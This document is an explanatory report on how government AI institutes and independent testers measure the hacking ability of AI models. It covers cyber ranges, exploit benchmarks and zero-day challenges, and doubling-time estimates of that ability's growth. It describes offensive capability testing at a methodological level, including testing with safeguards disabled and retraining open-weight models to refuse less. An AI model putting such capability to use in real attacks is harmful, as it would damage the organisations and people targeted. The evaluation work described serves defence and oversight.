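# What government AI institutes and independent testers report about the growth of AI hacking ability

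## Who tests AI models for hacking ability, and what do they measure?

Large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, can write code, run commands on a computer and respond to the results. The same skills let a model search a computer system for weaknesses and exploit them. Defenders want this ability to find flaws before criminals do, and criminals want it too. Since 2023, government institutes in the UK and the US and a few testers outside government have tried to measure how good the models are at hacking and how quickly they improve. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* says the British institute tracks the pace so that governments can prepare. The institute also works with bodies such as the National Cyber Security Centre, which publishes advice for businesses.

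Four organisations supply much of the public evidence that does not come from AI developers. They differ considerably in who funds them and how they get access to the models.

### The testers

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, when the government announced the new name and, according to techUK's *The UK’s AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025), strengthened its focus on security risks. The institute has £66 million of public money a year and more than 100 technical staff, according to AISI's *About* page. It tests leading models before and after their release. Developers grant early access by agreement, and AISI describes its work with Anthropic, the maker of Claude, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, as voluntary. It publishes reports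 on single models, studies of trends across many models, and papers on testing methods. It also gives away much of its testing software.

Its American counterpart, housed in the US standards agency NIST, has had three names. NIST (2025) announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST's web page now calls it the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The latest change followed an executive order of 29 September 2026 that directs federal agencies to replace "AI" with "SI", for superintelligence, as Dickey reports in *AI by any other name?*. The body published most of its test results under the name CAISI.

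CAISI has far less money than AISI. Congress gave NIST $55 million for AI research and measurement in its last budget, of which $10 million went to CAISI, according to the *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). CAISI depends on voluntary agreements for access to models. In May 2026 it signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI continue under revised terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It has published much less. Recent entries on NIST's list concern Chinese models, and CAISI has also released draft guidance on evaluation methods. Its mandate includes assessing the systems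 of "adversaries" and the state of international competition, which is relevant to its comparisons of American and Chinese models.

Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, is a private company. CTech, an Israeli business news site, dates its founding to 2023 and reports contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic, so some of the developers whose models it tests are also its customers. It has raised $80 million from investors led by Sequoia and Redpoint, and its *Introducing Frontier AI Security* mentions millions in annual revenue and work for the British government on vetting models' hacking skills. Irregular publishes short assessments of new models and descriptions of its test suites, and OpenAI cites its results in system cards, the documents that developers issue alongside a new model. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, on an OpenAI model from 2026, describes joint work with OpenAI and praises the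 company's commitment to testing. These ties don't make Irregular's results wrong, but they are relevant to judging its independence.

The fourth tester, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), is a non-profit funded mainly by donations. It takes no payment from AI companies, though it accepts free use of their models, and it earns a little from a contract with the European AI Office. METR's *Updates* page reports about $71 million in new commitments over six months in 2026. Developers often give METR access to models before release. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen evaluation reports since March 2023 and marks twelve of them as partnerships with a developer. The other three, done without company involvement, cover the Chinese DeepSeek and Qwen models. METR mostly studies how long and how independently models can work on software, and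 whether their developers could lose control of them. Hacking is a minor part of its work, but METR is included here because AISI compares its own growth figures with METR's.

These bodies are more closely connected than they look. AISI is one of METR's donors, has published research with Irregular, and has run joint tests with CAISI since 2024. All four also need developers' cooperation to get access to unreleased models. When two of them report the same trend, their agreement is somewhat weaker evidence than agreement between two testers with no ties.

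### Four kinds of test

The earliest tests were multiple-choice quizzes. Testers then borrowed puzzles from hacking competitions, and later wrote their own tasks, each for a specific skill. They changed the tests each time because models were getting close to answering everything correctly. Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* describes this history and argues for moving next to whole attack scenarios.

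Narrow cyber tasks are the simplest tests still in wide use. For example, testers might build a toy web shop with a mistake in its login page and store a line of random text, called a flag, behind the login. The model gets the shop's address and has to retrieve the flag. If it succeeds, it has found and exploited that type of mistake in a place where testers had planted one. AISI's suite contains many such tasks, in areas such as web exploitation and reverse engineering (working out how a program functions by taking it apart). AISI also estimates how long each task would take a human expert. It timed real experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' guesses for the rest. AISI uses these times to calculate its "time horizon" figures, which the next section covers.

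In an exploit-development benchmark, testers give the model a known vulnerability and ask it for an exploit, a working method of using the flaw to take control of the program. The most important example for the government reports is ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes it as containing 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the component that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Scores rise in steps, from reaching the faulty code and crashing the program to making the program run code of the model's choosing. A model that reaches the top step has shown that it can weaponise a flaw in heavily used, real software, but not that it could have discovered the flaw. These flaws are also public, so a model may have read about them in training. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* notes that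 success on benchmarks of documented vulnerabilities in general can mix reasoning with recall.

A cyber range is a simulated network in which the model must carry out an attack from beginning to end. AISI's main range, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network with about 20 machines across four sub-networks. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI and CAISI estimate that it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The model starts with a foothold inside the network and must explore, gain further access, and use what it finds on one machine to reach the next. AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", is a seven-step attack on a simulated industrial control system. Testers can count complete runs or average the number of steps reached, and the average lets them compare models even when none of them finishes.

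Completing a range proves only that a model can plan over a long stretch, recover from dead ends and combine different skills without a human in a small and weakly defended network. "The Last Ones" has no defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, and its designers built in a route to the end.

The most realistic kind of test uses real products in which nobody has planted a flaw. Irregular's FrontierCyber tests models on products such as phones, databases and browsers. Each challenge specifies the exact version and set-up of the system under attack (the environment), the result the model must reach (the objective), and where the model starts and what tools, information and budget it has (the configuration). In one challenge, the model controls an ordinary app with no special permissions on a physical phone and must get a file from the phone's Downloads folder. The testers put a hidden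 flag where only a successful attack would reveal it, so they can confirm a success without knowing the method in advance.

If the software is up to date, a success here often means that the model found a zero-day, a vulnerability that the software's maker does not know about. (FrontierCyber also includes some older versions with known flaws, which are labeled as such.) Failure is harder to interpret than on a task with a planted flaw, because a real phone may have no flaw the model could find, and the testers don't know whether it does. Irregular therefore predicts the difficulty of every challenge, sorts the challenges into four bands from Easy to Elite, and judges models on the whole suite, never on a single challenge.

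These tests are ordered by realism, which only loosely matches difficulty. The most advanced exploits against Chrome's JavaScript engine may well require more skill than most steps in an attack on a simulated office network.

### What a score depends on

Every result from these tests comes with conditions attached, and five of them can move a score a lot.

The first is the token budget. Models read and write text in small chunks called tokens, and the budget caps how many a model may use in one attempt, which in effect limits how long it can work. AISI says evaluators cap tokens, steps, time or money to keep tests affordable and comparable. It allows 2.5 million tokens on a narrow task when it calculates time horizons, and up to 100 million on a range. AISI acknowledges that results under the lower cap understate what the models can do, but it keeps the cap so that older and newer models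 face the same limit.

A language model by itself only produces text, so testers also need a scaffold, software that runs the commands in that text and feeds the output back so the model can continue. A simple scaffold does little else, while a more elaborate one might keep notes, supply specialised tools or split the work among several copies of the model. AISI uses a simple scaffold for its narrow tasks, which again lowers the scores and makes them easier to compare.

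Developers save many versions of a model during development, called checkpoints, and testers can test more than one under the same model name. In spring 2026, AISI tested two checkpoints of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and got different results, so a score for "Mythos Preview" is ambiguous unless the checkpoint is also given.

Safeguards, which include a model's training to refuse harmful requests and the filters and monitoring around it, change what a test measures. A test measures roughly what an ordinary user could get from the model if safeguards are on, and what the model is able to do if they are off. AISI and CAISI generally want to measure what the model is able to do, and in their joint work they tested American models with the system-level safeguards disabled, though these are switched on in the public versions.

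Whether safeguards protect anyone depends on how the developer releases the model. People can use a closed-weight model only through the developer, who runs it on computers they control and can keep the filters in place. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the parameters (the numbers that make up the trained model) and run it on their own machines without the filters. They can also retrain it to refuse less, so the score without safeguards is the one to worry about. Testers can also examine an open-weight model without the developer's permission.

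The last condition is how many attempts the model gets and how they are counted. Models behave somewhat randomly, so the same model may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Some results give the average success rate, others the share of tasks that the model solved at least once. If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A model that solves a task 10% of the time therefore has a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts. An attacker who can retry freely may care more about the chance of at least one success than about the average success rate. Small samples also make results noisy. AISI and CAISI gave models ten attempts at "The Last Ones". A model with a true success rate of 50% would have three or fewer successes, or seven or more, in about one out of three such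 sets of ten.

In a hypothetical example of how these conditions combine, one model is tested on 20 tasks. It always solves eight of them using fewer than 2 million tokens. Six others need between 2 and 10 million tokens, and the model solves each of these half the time when it has enough. It cannot solve the remaining six.

| Token budget | Attempts and counting | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million | One attempt | 8 of 20 (40%) |
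| 2 million | Five attempts, solved at least once | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| 10 million | One attempt | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| 10 million | Five attempts, solved at least once | about 14 of 20 (69%) |

Extra attempts don't help under the low cap, because the model runs out of tokens every time. Under the high cap, they add another 14 percentage points. If one tester had published the top row last year and another published the bottom row this year, AI hacking ability would seem to have grown sharply, even though both had tested the same model.

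### From a score to a trend

To show that hacking ability is growing, testers have to give several generations of models the same tasks under the same conditions. Two models are not really enough, because the newer one may not be typical. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, published by AISI, is a good example of this design and covers two cyber ranges and seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. The study also varies the computing budget to separate the effect of a newer model from the effect of a longer run.

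CAISI compares models even when they haven't all attempted the same tasks. It combines results from several benchmarks using a statistical method related to the one exam boards use to compare pupils who sat different papers. The method estimates how hard each task is and how able each model is, then places all the models on one scale. It works better when the models have many tasks in common.

Realistic tests make long-term trends harder to measure, because makers of phones and databases patch their products and a zero-day stops being secret once someone reports it. Irregular deals with this by freezing the challenges, software versions and scoring rules into a dated snapshot. It still warns against comparing one model's June run with another's September run on the same snapshot, because the challenges may have become easier in between. To measure a new model's improvement over an old one,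 testers have to run both again at the same time.

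## How fast does the UK institute say AI hacking ability is growing?

AISI bases its growth figures on its narrow cyber tasks because it has many of them and can give the same ones to old and new models. The full suite has 96 tasks. AISI's July 2026 post *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the subset of 70 that the institute uses for comparisons with older models. The tasks cover skills such as web exploitation, reverse engineering, vulnerability research and cryptography. AISI sorts them into four levels by the experience a person would typically need to complete them.

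| Level | Who could typically solve the tasks | Tasks in the 70-task subset |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Someone with a technical background but little security experience, such as a data analyst | 18 |
| Apprentice | Someone with roughly 1–3 years in cybersecurity | 25 |
| Practitioner | Someone with 3–10 years | 19 |
| Expert | Someone with more than 10 years | 8 |

The labels are rough. In December 2025, AISI equated apprentice level with less than one year of experience, but seven months later it equated the same level with one to three years. The subset also has only eight tasks at the top level, expert, so each task accounts for 12.5 percentage points of the score at that level.

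### Success rates from 2023 to 2026

In late 2023, the best models succeeded in fewer than 9% of their attempts at apprentice tasks. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 after two years of testing, gives the rate as just over 10% in early 2024 and 50% by the time of the report. These figures are for the best model so far at each date, and AISI normally gave each model ten attempts per task. In 2025, AISI also tested the first model that could complete any expert-level task. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* repeated these results for the press but mistakenly described the expert task as needing "up to" ten years of experience, when AISI had written more than ten.

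AISI's earlier publications are harder to fit into the same trend. AISI described its first technical post, from May 2024, as a snapshot of its methods and results. It then published joint pre-release tests with its American counterpart, covering Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and OpenAI's o1 in December. In the o1 report, US AISI (2024) based the American half of the hacking tests on Cybench, a public collection of problems from hacking competitions. Cybench scores and success rates on AISI's apprentice tasks measure different things, so they should not be combined into one trend.

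In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's new model succeeded 73% of the time on expert tasks, the top level. No model had completed an expert task before April 2025. Test conditions explain part of the contrast with the older apprentice figures, because AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt on practitioner and expert tasks and 2.5 million on the easier ones.

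Later that month, AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with the same 50-million-token limit. OpenAI published the results, with margins of error, in the model's system card, next to those for its predecessor, GPT-5.4.

| Model | Expert tasks: average success per attempt | Expert tasks: solved at least once in five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 52.4% ± 19.2 | 71.4% ± 19.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 66.7% ± 15.9 | 90.5% ± 12.9 |

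These margins are wide because there are so few expert tasks. The scores in the right-hand column are exactly what a set of 21 tasks would give if GPT-5.4 solved 15 and GPT-5.5 solved 19, and the margins match ordinary 95% intervals for a sample that size. Solving one more or one fewer task would change a score by almost five points. AISI quoted the 73% for Mythos Preview without a margin in its text, but a similar one must apply, so the six-point gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 is far too small to rank them. AISI judged GPT-5.5 the strongest model overall on its narrow tasks, but within the margin of error. The 14-point gain from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 is more reliable than the overlapping margins suggest, since both models presumably faced the same tasks and an unusually easy or hard selection would have affected them both.

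GPT-5.5 scored 100% on all the lower levels, so success rates on those levels can't show any further growth. Even below 100%, success rates are an awkward measure of speed, because it's unclear whether a rise from 10% to 50% on apprentice tasks is faster or slower than a rise from zero to 73% on expert tasks. AISI therefore uses a measure that puts tasks of every difficulty on one scale.

### From task results to a time horizon

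A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a chosen probability of success, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. AISI has published horizons for 50% and 80% success, and has concentrated on 80% since May 2026.

AISI starts with the measured or estimated time an expert needs for each task. It then runs the model on every task in the suite, with the cap of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and records how often it succeeds on each. Models tend to succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. AISI fits a curve to this decline and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 80% success.

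AISI has named the type of curve in its posts on the trend but has not printed the equation. The Trends Report credits METR with the method, and in AISI's *More compute, more capability* the institute calls its fit a "penalised-logistic" one. A logistic curve is S-shaped and here runs from nearly 100% for very short tasks to nearly 0% for very long ones. METR also uses a logistic curve, which comes to this:

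*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *H*₅₀)^*b*)

Here *t* is the time an expert needs for the task and *p*(*t*) is the model's chance of success. *H*₅₀ is the 50% time horizon, and *b* describes how steeply success falls off. Setting *p* to 0.8 and solving for *t* gives the 80% horizon:

*H*₈₀ = *H*₅₀ × (1/4)^(1/*b*)

An invented model with a 50% horizon of 64 minutes and *b* = 1 would have a 94% chance of success on a 4-minute task, 80% on a 16-minute task, 50% on a 64-minute task and 20% on a task of a little over four hours. Its 80% horizon is therefore 16 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon. With a flatter curve, *b* = 0.5, the 80% horizon would fall to 4 minutes while the 50% horizon stayed at 64. Horizons from two testers are comparable only if both use the same success rate. Otherwise, one headline may report an hour and another a few minutes for the same model.

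A "penalised" fit counts extreme parameter values against a curve when choosing the best one. The penalty matters mainly when a model solves nearly every task, because there are then almost no failures to show where the curve should begin to fall. Without the penalty, the fit could put the horizon almost anywhere beyond the longest task.

AISI gives the example of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, which has an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. AISI says this means that, with 2.5 million tokens per task, the model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take human experts 16 minutes, provided the tasks resemble those in the suite. The horizon does not measure how long the model itself works. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of coding agents that relies on METR's horizons, warns against reading them as the time an agent can work unattended.

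AISI calls human time an inexact measure of how hard a task is for a model, because models struggle with some tasks that people finish quickly, and easily complete others that people find hard. AISI looked at the fewest tokens any model had needed to solve each of 78 hacking tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks. The number rose fairly regularly with the time a skilled person would need, though with wide scatter, so expert time evidently reflects, to some extent, how much work a task takes a model. AISI also found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the suite. A rising horizon is therefore an average over uneven progress, and a model with a two-hour horizon can still fail at a task that takes an expert five minutes.

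### From horizons to a doubling time

The next step is to plot time horizons against time. AISI uses only the models that were the most capable at a given moment, and fits an exponential curve through them:

*H*(*m*) = *H*(0) × 2^(*m*/*D*)

*H*(0) is the horizon at the start, *H*(*m*) the horizon *m* months later, and *D* the doubling time in months. On a logarithmic scale the curve becomes a straight line:

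log₂ *H*(*m*) = log₂ *H*(0) + *m*/*D*

The slope of the line is 1/*D*, so the doubling time is one divided by the fitted slope. *The Customer Is the Builder* does the same with METR's data, fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against each model's release date.

Small differences in doubling time matter a lot after a year or two. The table starts from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes and applies two doubling times AISI has published.

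| Doubling time | Growth in 12 months | Horizon after 12 months | Horizon after 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 2.8 times | about 45 minutes | about 2 hours |
| 4.7 months | 5.9 times | about 94 minutes | about 9 hours |

AISI describes the exponential trend as an imperfect model of past results, not a prediction or a fixed law.

The formula also shows that a tester can be badly wrong about how long a task models can do and still be about right about how fast that length is growing. If AISI's experts were slow and every task time in the suite is twice what it should be, every horizon would also be twice what it should be. The line would shift upwards, but its slope and the doubling time would stay the same. Errors that are proportionally larger for long tasks than for short ones would change the slope. The 50% and 80% horizons also double at the same pace as long as the steepness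 *b* stays the same from one model to the next, because they then differ by a constant factor.

### Eight months, then 4.7

AISI made its first estimate in November 2025 and published it in the Trends Report the next month. The length of hacking tasks that models could complete half the time had risen from less than ten minutes in early 2023 to more than an hour by mid-2025, doubling about every eight months. AISI called this doubling time "an estimated upper bound", which means that the true one could be shorter. That qualification isn't in the press release, which gives the length of "some cyber tasks" as "roughly doubling every eight months". AISI later said that its estimate had also been eight months for the length of tasks that models could complete 80% of the time.

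In February 2026, AISI calculated that the 80% horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, when OpenAI's o1-preview became the first reasoning model. Reasoning models are trained to work through a problem step by step before they answer. AISI kept the figure internal until publishing it in May.

The two figures cover different periods, so they don't show that progress nearly doubled in speed between November and February. The Trends Report traced growth back to early 2023, while the February estimate left out everything before late 2024. If horizons had doubled every 14 months for 20 months, and then every 4.7 months for the next 12, there would have been four doublings in 32 months, or one every eight months on average. Measuring only the last 12 months would give a doubling time of 4.7 months. Both figures would be correct, even though the pace hadn't changed in the last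 three months.

The Trends Report also relied on experts' estimates of task lengths, whereas the May post uses measured times for more than a third of the tasks, which makes the two numbers a little harder still to compare. The best reading is that growth sped up when reasoning models arrived, and that AISI's first estimate averaged the growth before and after that change. AISI can fairly call this an acceleration, but most of it happened earlier than the two dates suggest.

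Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 followed in April 2026, and both were well above the 4.7-month line. In May, AISI said it was unclear whether they were an isolated break or the start of a new, faster trend. This is hard to judge partly because the suite could barely measure them. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt.

### Where the "four months" came from

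British ministers have quoted a different number. On 15 April 2026, Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, and Dan Jarvis, the security minister, wrote to business leaders about Mythos and the risk of AI-assisted attacks. In the letter, *AI cyber threats*, they said AISI assessed "frontier model capabilities" to be doubling every four months, compared with every eight months previously (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026).

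The eight-month figure is clearly the November 2025 estimate. The four-month figure doesn't exactly match anything AISI published around that time. Its report on Mythos Preview, from the same week, gives no doubling time. The most likely source is the 4.7-month estimate that AISI's May post says it had held since February, though 4.7 would normally round to five. AISI may instead have given ministers a newer internal figure that took Mythos Preview into account. The May post does include a four-month doubling time, but it is for METR's software tasks with Mythos Preview included.

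Rounding 4.7 months to four raises the horizon's yearly growth from 5.9-fold to eightfold. The ministers also left out every condition attached to the estimate. AISI measured the length of self-contained hacking tasks that models complete with 80% reliability under a fairly low token cap. "Capabilities are doubling" suggests something broader, as if models could do twice the damage every four months, but a horizon that grows from 16 minutes to 32 does not imply that. The letter presents the figure right after AISI's tests of Mythos, so readers would probably take it as a result of those tests. If it came from the February estimate, it was older than the model. However, Mythos Preview was well above the trend, so Kendall and Jarvis did not overstate the pace of progress that spring.

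### How firm is 4.7 months?

AISI tested its estimate by leaving out one model at a time and fitting the curve again. The doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so no single model is responsible for the trend. Starting again from 16 minutes, the horizon would reach about 122 minutes after a year at the faster rate and about 84 minutes at the slower one.

That test covers only one source of error. All the refits use the same tasks and expert times, so a fault in either would affect them all. A full margin of error would therefore be wider than the range of 4.1 to 5.0 months.

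AISI's trend is based on a small number of models. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a paper from AISI, lists ten models that the institute ran on 71 of its narrow tasks with a high token limit. Anthropic and OpenAI made all ten, which came out between April 2025 and April 2026. The trend line uses only some of them, those that were the best at hacking when they came out. In practice, the "frontier" in AISI's trend consists of the best models from two companies, and AISI has even fewer models for the earlier years.

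The expert time estimates are a more serious worry. A doubling time of 4.7 months means a little over three doublings in the about 15 months from late 2024 to February 2026. If the experts had judged the shorter tasks correctly but put the longer ones at twice their true length, there would be one fewer doubling, and the doubling time would rise to nearly seven months. There is no sign that AISI's experts made this mistake, and they could as easily have underestimated the longer tasks. But AISI has few measured times for its longest tasks, and there is more room for error in estimating a day's work than ten minutes' work.

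AISI also points out that its suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more. A model that could do 80% of all hacking tasks of that length would have about a one-in-four chance of being able to do all six that AISI chose, and a model that could do 60% would have about a one-in-twenty chance. Mythos Preview's success on all six is therefore good evidence that it can do most such tasks, but little evidence of whether the true share is 80% or 98%.

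This weakness affects the estimates for the newest models much more than the 4.7-month figure. The models behind that figure mostly failed at the longest tasks under the 2.5-million-token cap, and their 80% horizons were far shorter than eight hours, so AISI could estimate their horizons from the many shorter tasks in its suite. For Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, it had to rely on the six long tasks, and the error bands for both models have very high upper ends. AISI calculates these bands by randomly redrawing tasks and attempts a thousand times and recalculating the horizon each time. The bands clearly show that both models are above the old line, but not how far above.

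### Other estimates of the pace

The most obvious comparison is with METR, which measures time horizons for software work. AISI took METR's published results, applied its own 80% threshold and began with o1-preview, as in its hacking estimate. It got a doubling time of 4.2 months without Mythos Preview and 4.0 months with it. METR's own headline figures use the 50% horizon. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) quotes these doubling times from METR's updated set of tasks as 196 days (about 6.4 months) for 2019 to 2025, with a 95% interval of 162 to 223 days, and 131 days (about 4.3 months) since 2023, with an interval of 107 to 161 days.

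AISI's own software tests also show improvement, although AISI did not calculate a doubling time from them. In late 2023, the best models succeeded at fewer than 5% of software tasks that would take a person at least an hour. By mid-2025, they succeeded at over 40%, according to the *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

Studies of hacking tasks by people outside AISI are a closer match. In mid-2025, Peters (2025), in *ai task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, applied METR's method to five collections of hacking tasks, with estimated expert completion times from half a second to 25 hours. He covered models from the previous five years and found a doubling time of about five months. He called the work a rough research note and said he did it mainly to learn. In *extending cyber task horizons*, Peters (2025) named some of its limits, including that the models had only one attempt at each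 task, and announced a larger study with Jack Payne.

Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, did a more thorough study with ten professional security experts, also using METR's method. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, Lyptus found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. Using up to two million tokens, the best models in the study, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take experts about three hours.

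| Estimate | Tasks | Period | Doubling time in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | Hacking | Since early 2023 | 8 |
| AISI, February 2026 | Hacking | Since late 2024 | 4.7 |
| Peters, mid-2025 | Hacking | Previous five years | about 5 |
| Lyptus Research, in The Decoder | Hacking | Since 2019 | 9.8 |
| Lyptus Research, in The Decoder | Hacking | Since 2024 | 5.7 |
| METR, in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | Software | 2019–2025 | 6.4 |
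| METR, in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | Software | Since 2023 | 4.3 |
| METR's data, recalculated by AISI | Software | Since late 2024 | 4.2 |

AISI, Lyptus and METR all find a shorter doubling time when they measure from a later start date. This fits the explanation above for why AISI's estimate fell from eight months to 4.7. It also makes a real acceleration in the last few years more credible, since the three used different tasks. Estimates for the recent period made before Mythos Preview range from about four to six months. Lyptus's is the longest at 5.7 months, which means growth of 4.3 times a year, compared with 5.9 times for AISI's 4.7 months.

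The testers agree much less about the level of ability than about its growth. For mid-2025, Peters put the 50% horizon of the best models at six minutes, while AISI put it at over an hour. Different tasks, different ways of estimating expert time and the single attempt that Peters allowed could all contribute to this tenfold gap. The two studies still found broadly similar growth, which is what one would expect if most of their errors affect all models alike. The gap is a reason to distrust any statement that models "can now do" hacking tasks of a certain length, unless the tester and the test conditions are given.

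The studies' agreement on growth is fairly good evidence that AISI's result doesn't come from a quirk of its own tasks, but weaker evidence that the method measures the right thing. All the studies use METR's method, or something close to it, and test many of the same models. If the time experts take on a task is a misleading measure of its difficulty for machines, all the results share that flaw.

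### Estimates since May 2026

AISI measured the trend again in the summer of 2026, in its post *More compute, more capability*. It used models released over the previous year and tested budgets of 2.5 million and 50 million tokens per task. The trend was about 60% steeper with the larger budget, and AISI concluded that the doubling rate depends partly on the budget a tester chooses.

The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* gives the doubling times behind this comparison as 67 to 91 days with the smaller budget and 40 to 50 days with the larger. The smaller-budget figure is far shorter than the 4.7-month estimate (about 143 days), even though both use the same token cap. The difference is in the set of models, which now leaves out the slower period before mid-2025 and includes GPT-5.5 and the later Claude Opus 4.8.

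A rough check gives a similar growth rate. Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes in September 2025, and by summer 2026 AISI put the current frontier at roughly two hours with the same cap. That is three doublings in about seven to nine months, or one every 70 to 90 days. This slightly overstates the growth rate, because Sonnet 4.5 was somewhat behind the best hacking models of its day.

These figures are much less certain than the 4.7 months. They cover only a year of releases, and the spring 2026 models come at the end, where points most affect the slope of a fitted line. AISI was also least able to measure the horizons of these models. If their jump was a one-off, a line fitted to the past year would show a pace that won't last. At 67 to 91 days per doubling, the horizon would grow between 16 and 44 times in a year. At 40 to 50 days it would grow more than 150 times, so a one-hour horizon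 would exceed 150 hours, or nearly four 40-hour working weeks. The longest task in AISI's suite is 12 hours, so the suite could not confirm growth at either rate. METR deals with a similar problem by excluding models with a 50% horizon above 16 hours from its trend, and *The Customer Is the Builder* does the same.

AISI used the summer calculation to make a point about token budgets and did not present the result as a new official doubling time. Still, the result indicates that, with the cap unchanged, the hacking ability of the past year's models doubled faster than once every 4.7 months.

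AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) described "a rapid advance in cyber capability since April 2026", citing two new OpenAI models that had solved the institute's hardest cyber range. That supports continued fast progress after Mythos Preview, but it can't settle which doubling time is right, because AISI calculates its horizons from the narrow suite. In May, the institute explained that it had too few ranges to calculate horizons from them.

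## Can AI models carry out a whole network attack in simulation?

To steal a company's research files, an attacker usually has to explore the network, steal login details, move from machine to machine and try something else when they get stuck. AISI's narrow tasks test such skills one at a time, while its cyber ranges test whether models can combine them. In March 2026, no model AISI had tested could finish a range. In December, AISI reported that two OpenAI models had solved its hardest range in every completed run.

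### AISI's three ranges

"The Last Ones", the small simulated company network, is the easiest of the three ranges with published results. The model starts without login credentials and must reach a protected database, according to The Decoder.

AISI first estimated that this would take a human expert about 14 hours, but by April 2026 it had raised the estimate to 20. Its post on Mythos Preview that month gives the higher figure without explaining the change. AISI scores models by the steps they complete, so the revision doesn't affect any model's score, but it does affect the result when those scores are converted into hours of human work. Going from 14 hours to 20 is about half a doubling, so at AISI's figure of 4.7 months per doubling, the new estimate alone would look like more than two months of progress.

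The target in "Cooling Tower" is an industrial control system, the kind of equipment that runs machinery in a factory or power station. "Cooling Tower" has seven steps and "The Last Ones" has 32, but models completed "The Last Ones" first, so the number of steps is evidently a poor guide to difficulty.

In April, AISI warned that ranges without defences would soon be so easy that they could not be used to distinguish between the best models. It has since built a series of harder ones in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The hardest, "Zero Energy", has stronger security controls, and AISI did not plant a route to the goal.

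| | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated target | Small company network | Industrial control system | Company doing sensitive commercial research |
| Route to the goal | Planted, 32 steps | Planted, 7 steps | None planted |
| Defences | Weak, nobody responding | Weak, nobody responding | Strong controls and automated protection, nobody responding |
| AISI first reported a full solve | April 2026 | May 2026 | December 2026 |

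### How far models got before any of them finished

AISI's March 2026 study, *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, tested seven models on the two older ranges, at a time when no attempt got all the way through. A month later, AISI published a chart of results on "The Last Ones" for nine models, evidently the same seven plus GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview, which are too recent for the March study. The number of attempts behind each average varies a lot.

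| Model | Attempts, up to 10 million tokens | Attempts, from 10 to 100 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10 | None |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 10 | None |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15 | 5 |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 15 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15 | 5 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 10 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 | 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 10 | 10 |

AISI can therefore compare the oldest and newest models only at budgets up to 10 million tokens. Above that, the averages for four of the models come from just five attempts each.

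Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, got furthest of the seven models. With up to 100 million tokens, it completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps. The slightly newer GPT-5.4 did not beat it.

AISI found that models kept making progress as their budgets rose to 100 million tokens, and later added that recent models gain disproportionately from higher limits. A plausible reason is that older models that get stuck spend the extra tokens repeating themselves, while newer ones find another approach. Whatever the reason, the gap between old and new models looks smaller under a tight budget. Raising the limit takes only money, so an attacker with no hacking knowledge could get the same benefit.

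The averages don't measure skill evenly, because some steps are much harder than others. A model stuck at step 16 also gets no credit for later steps it could have done, so an increase from 16 steps to 22 doesn't mean a model is 38% better at hacking.

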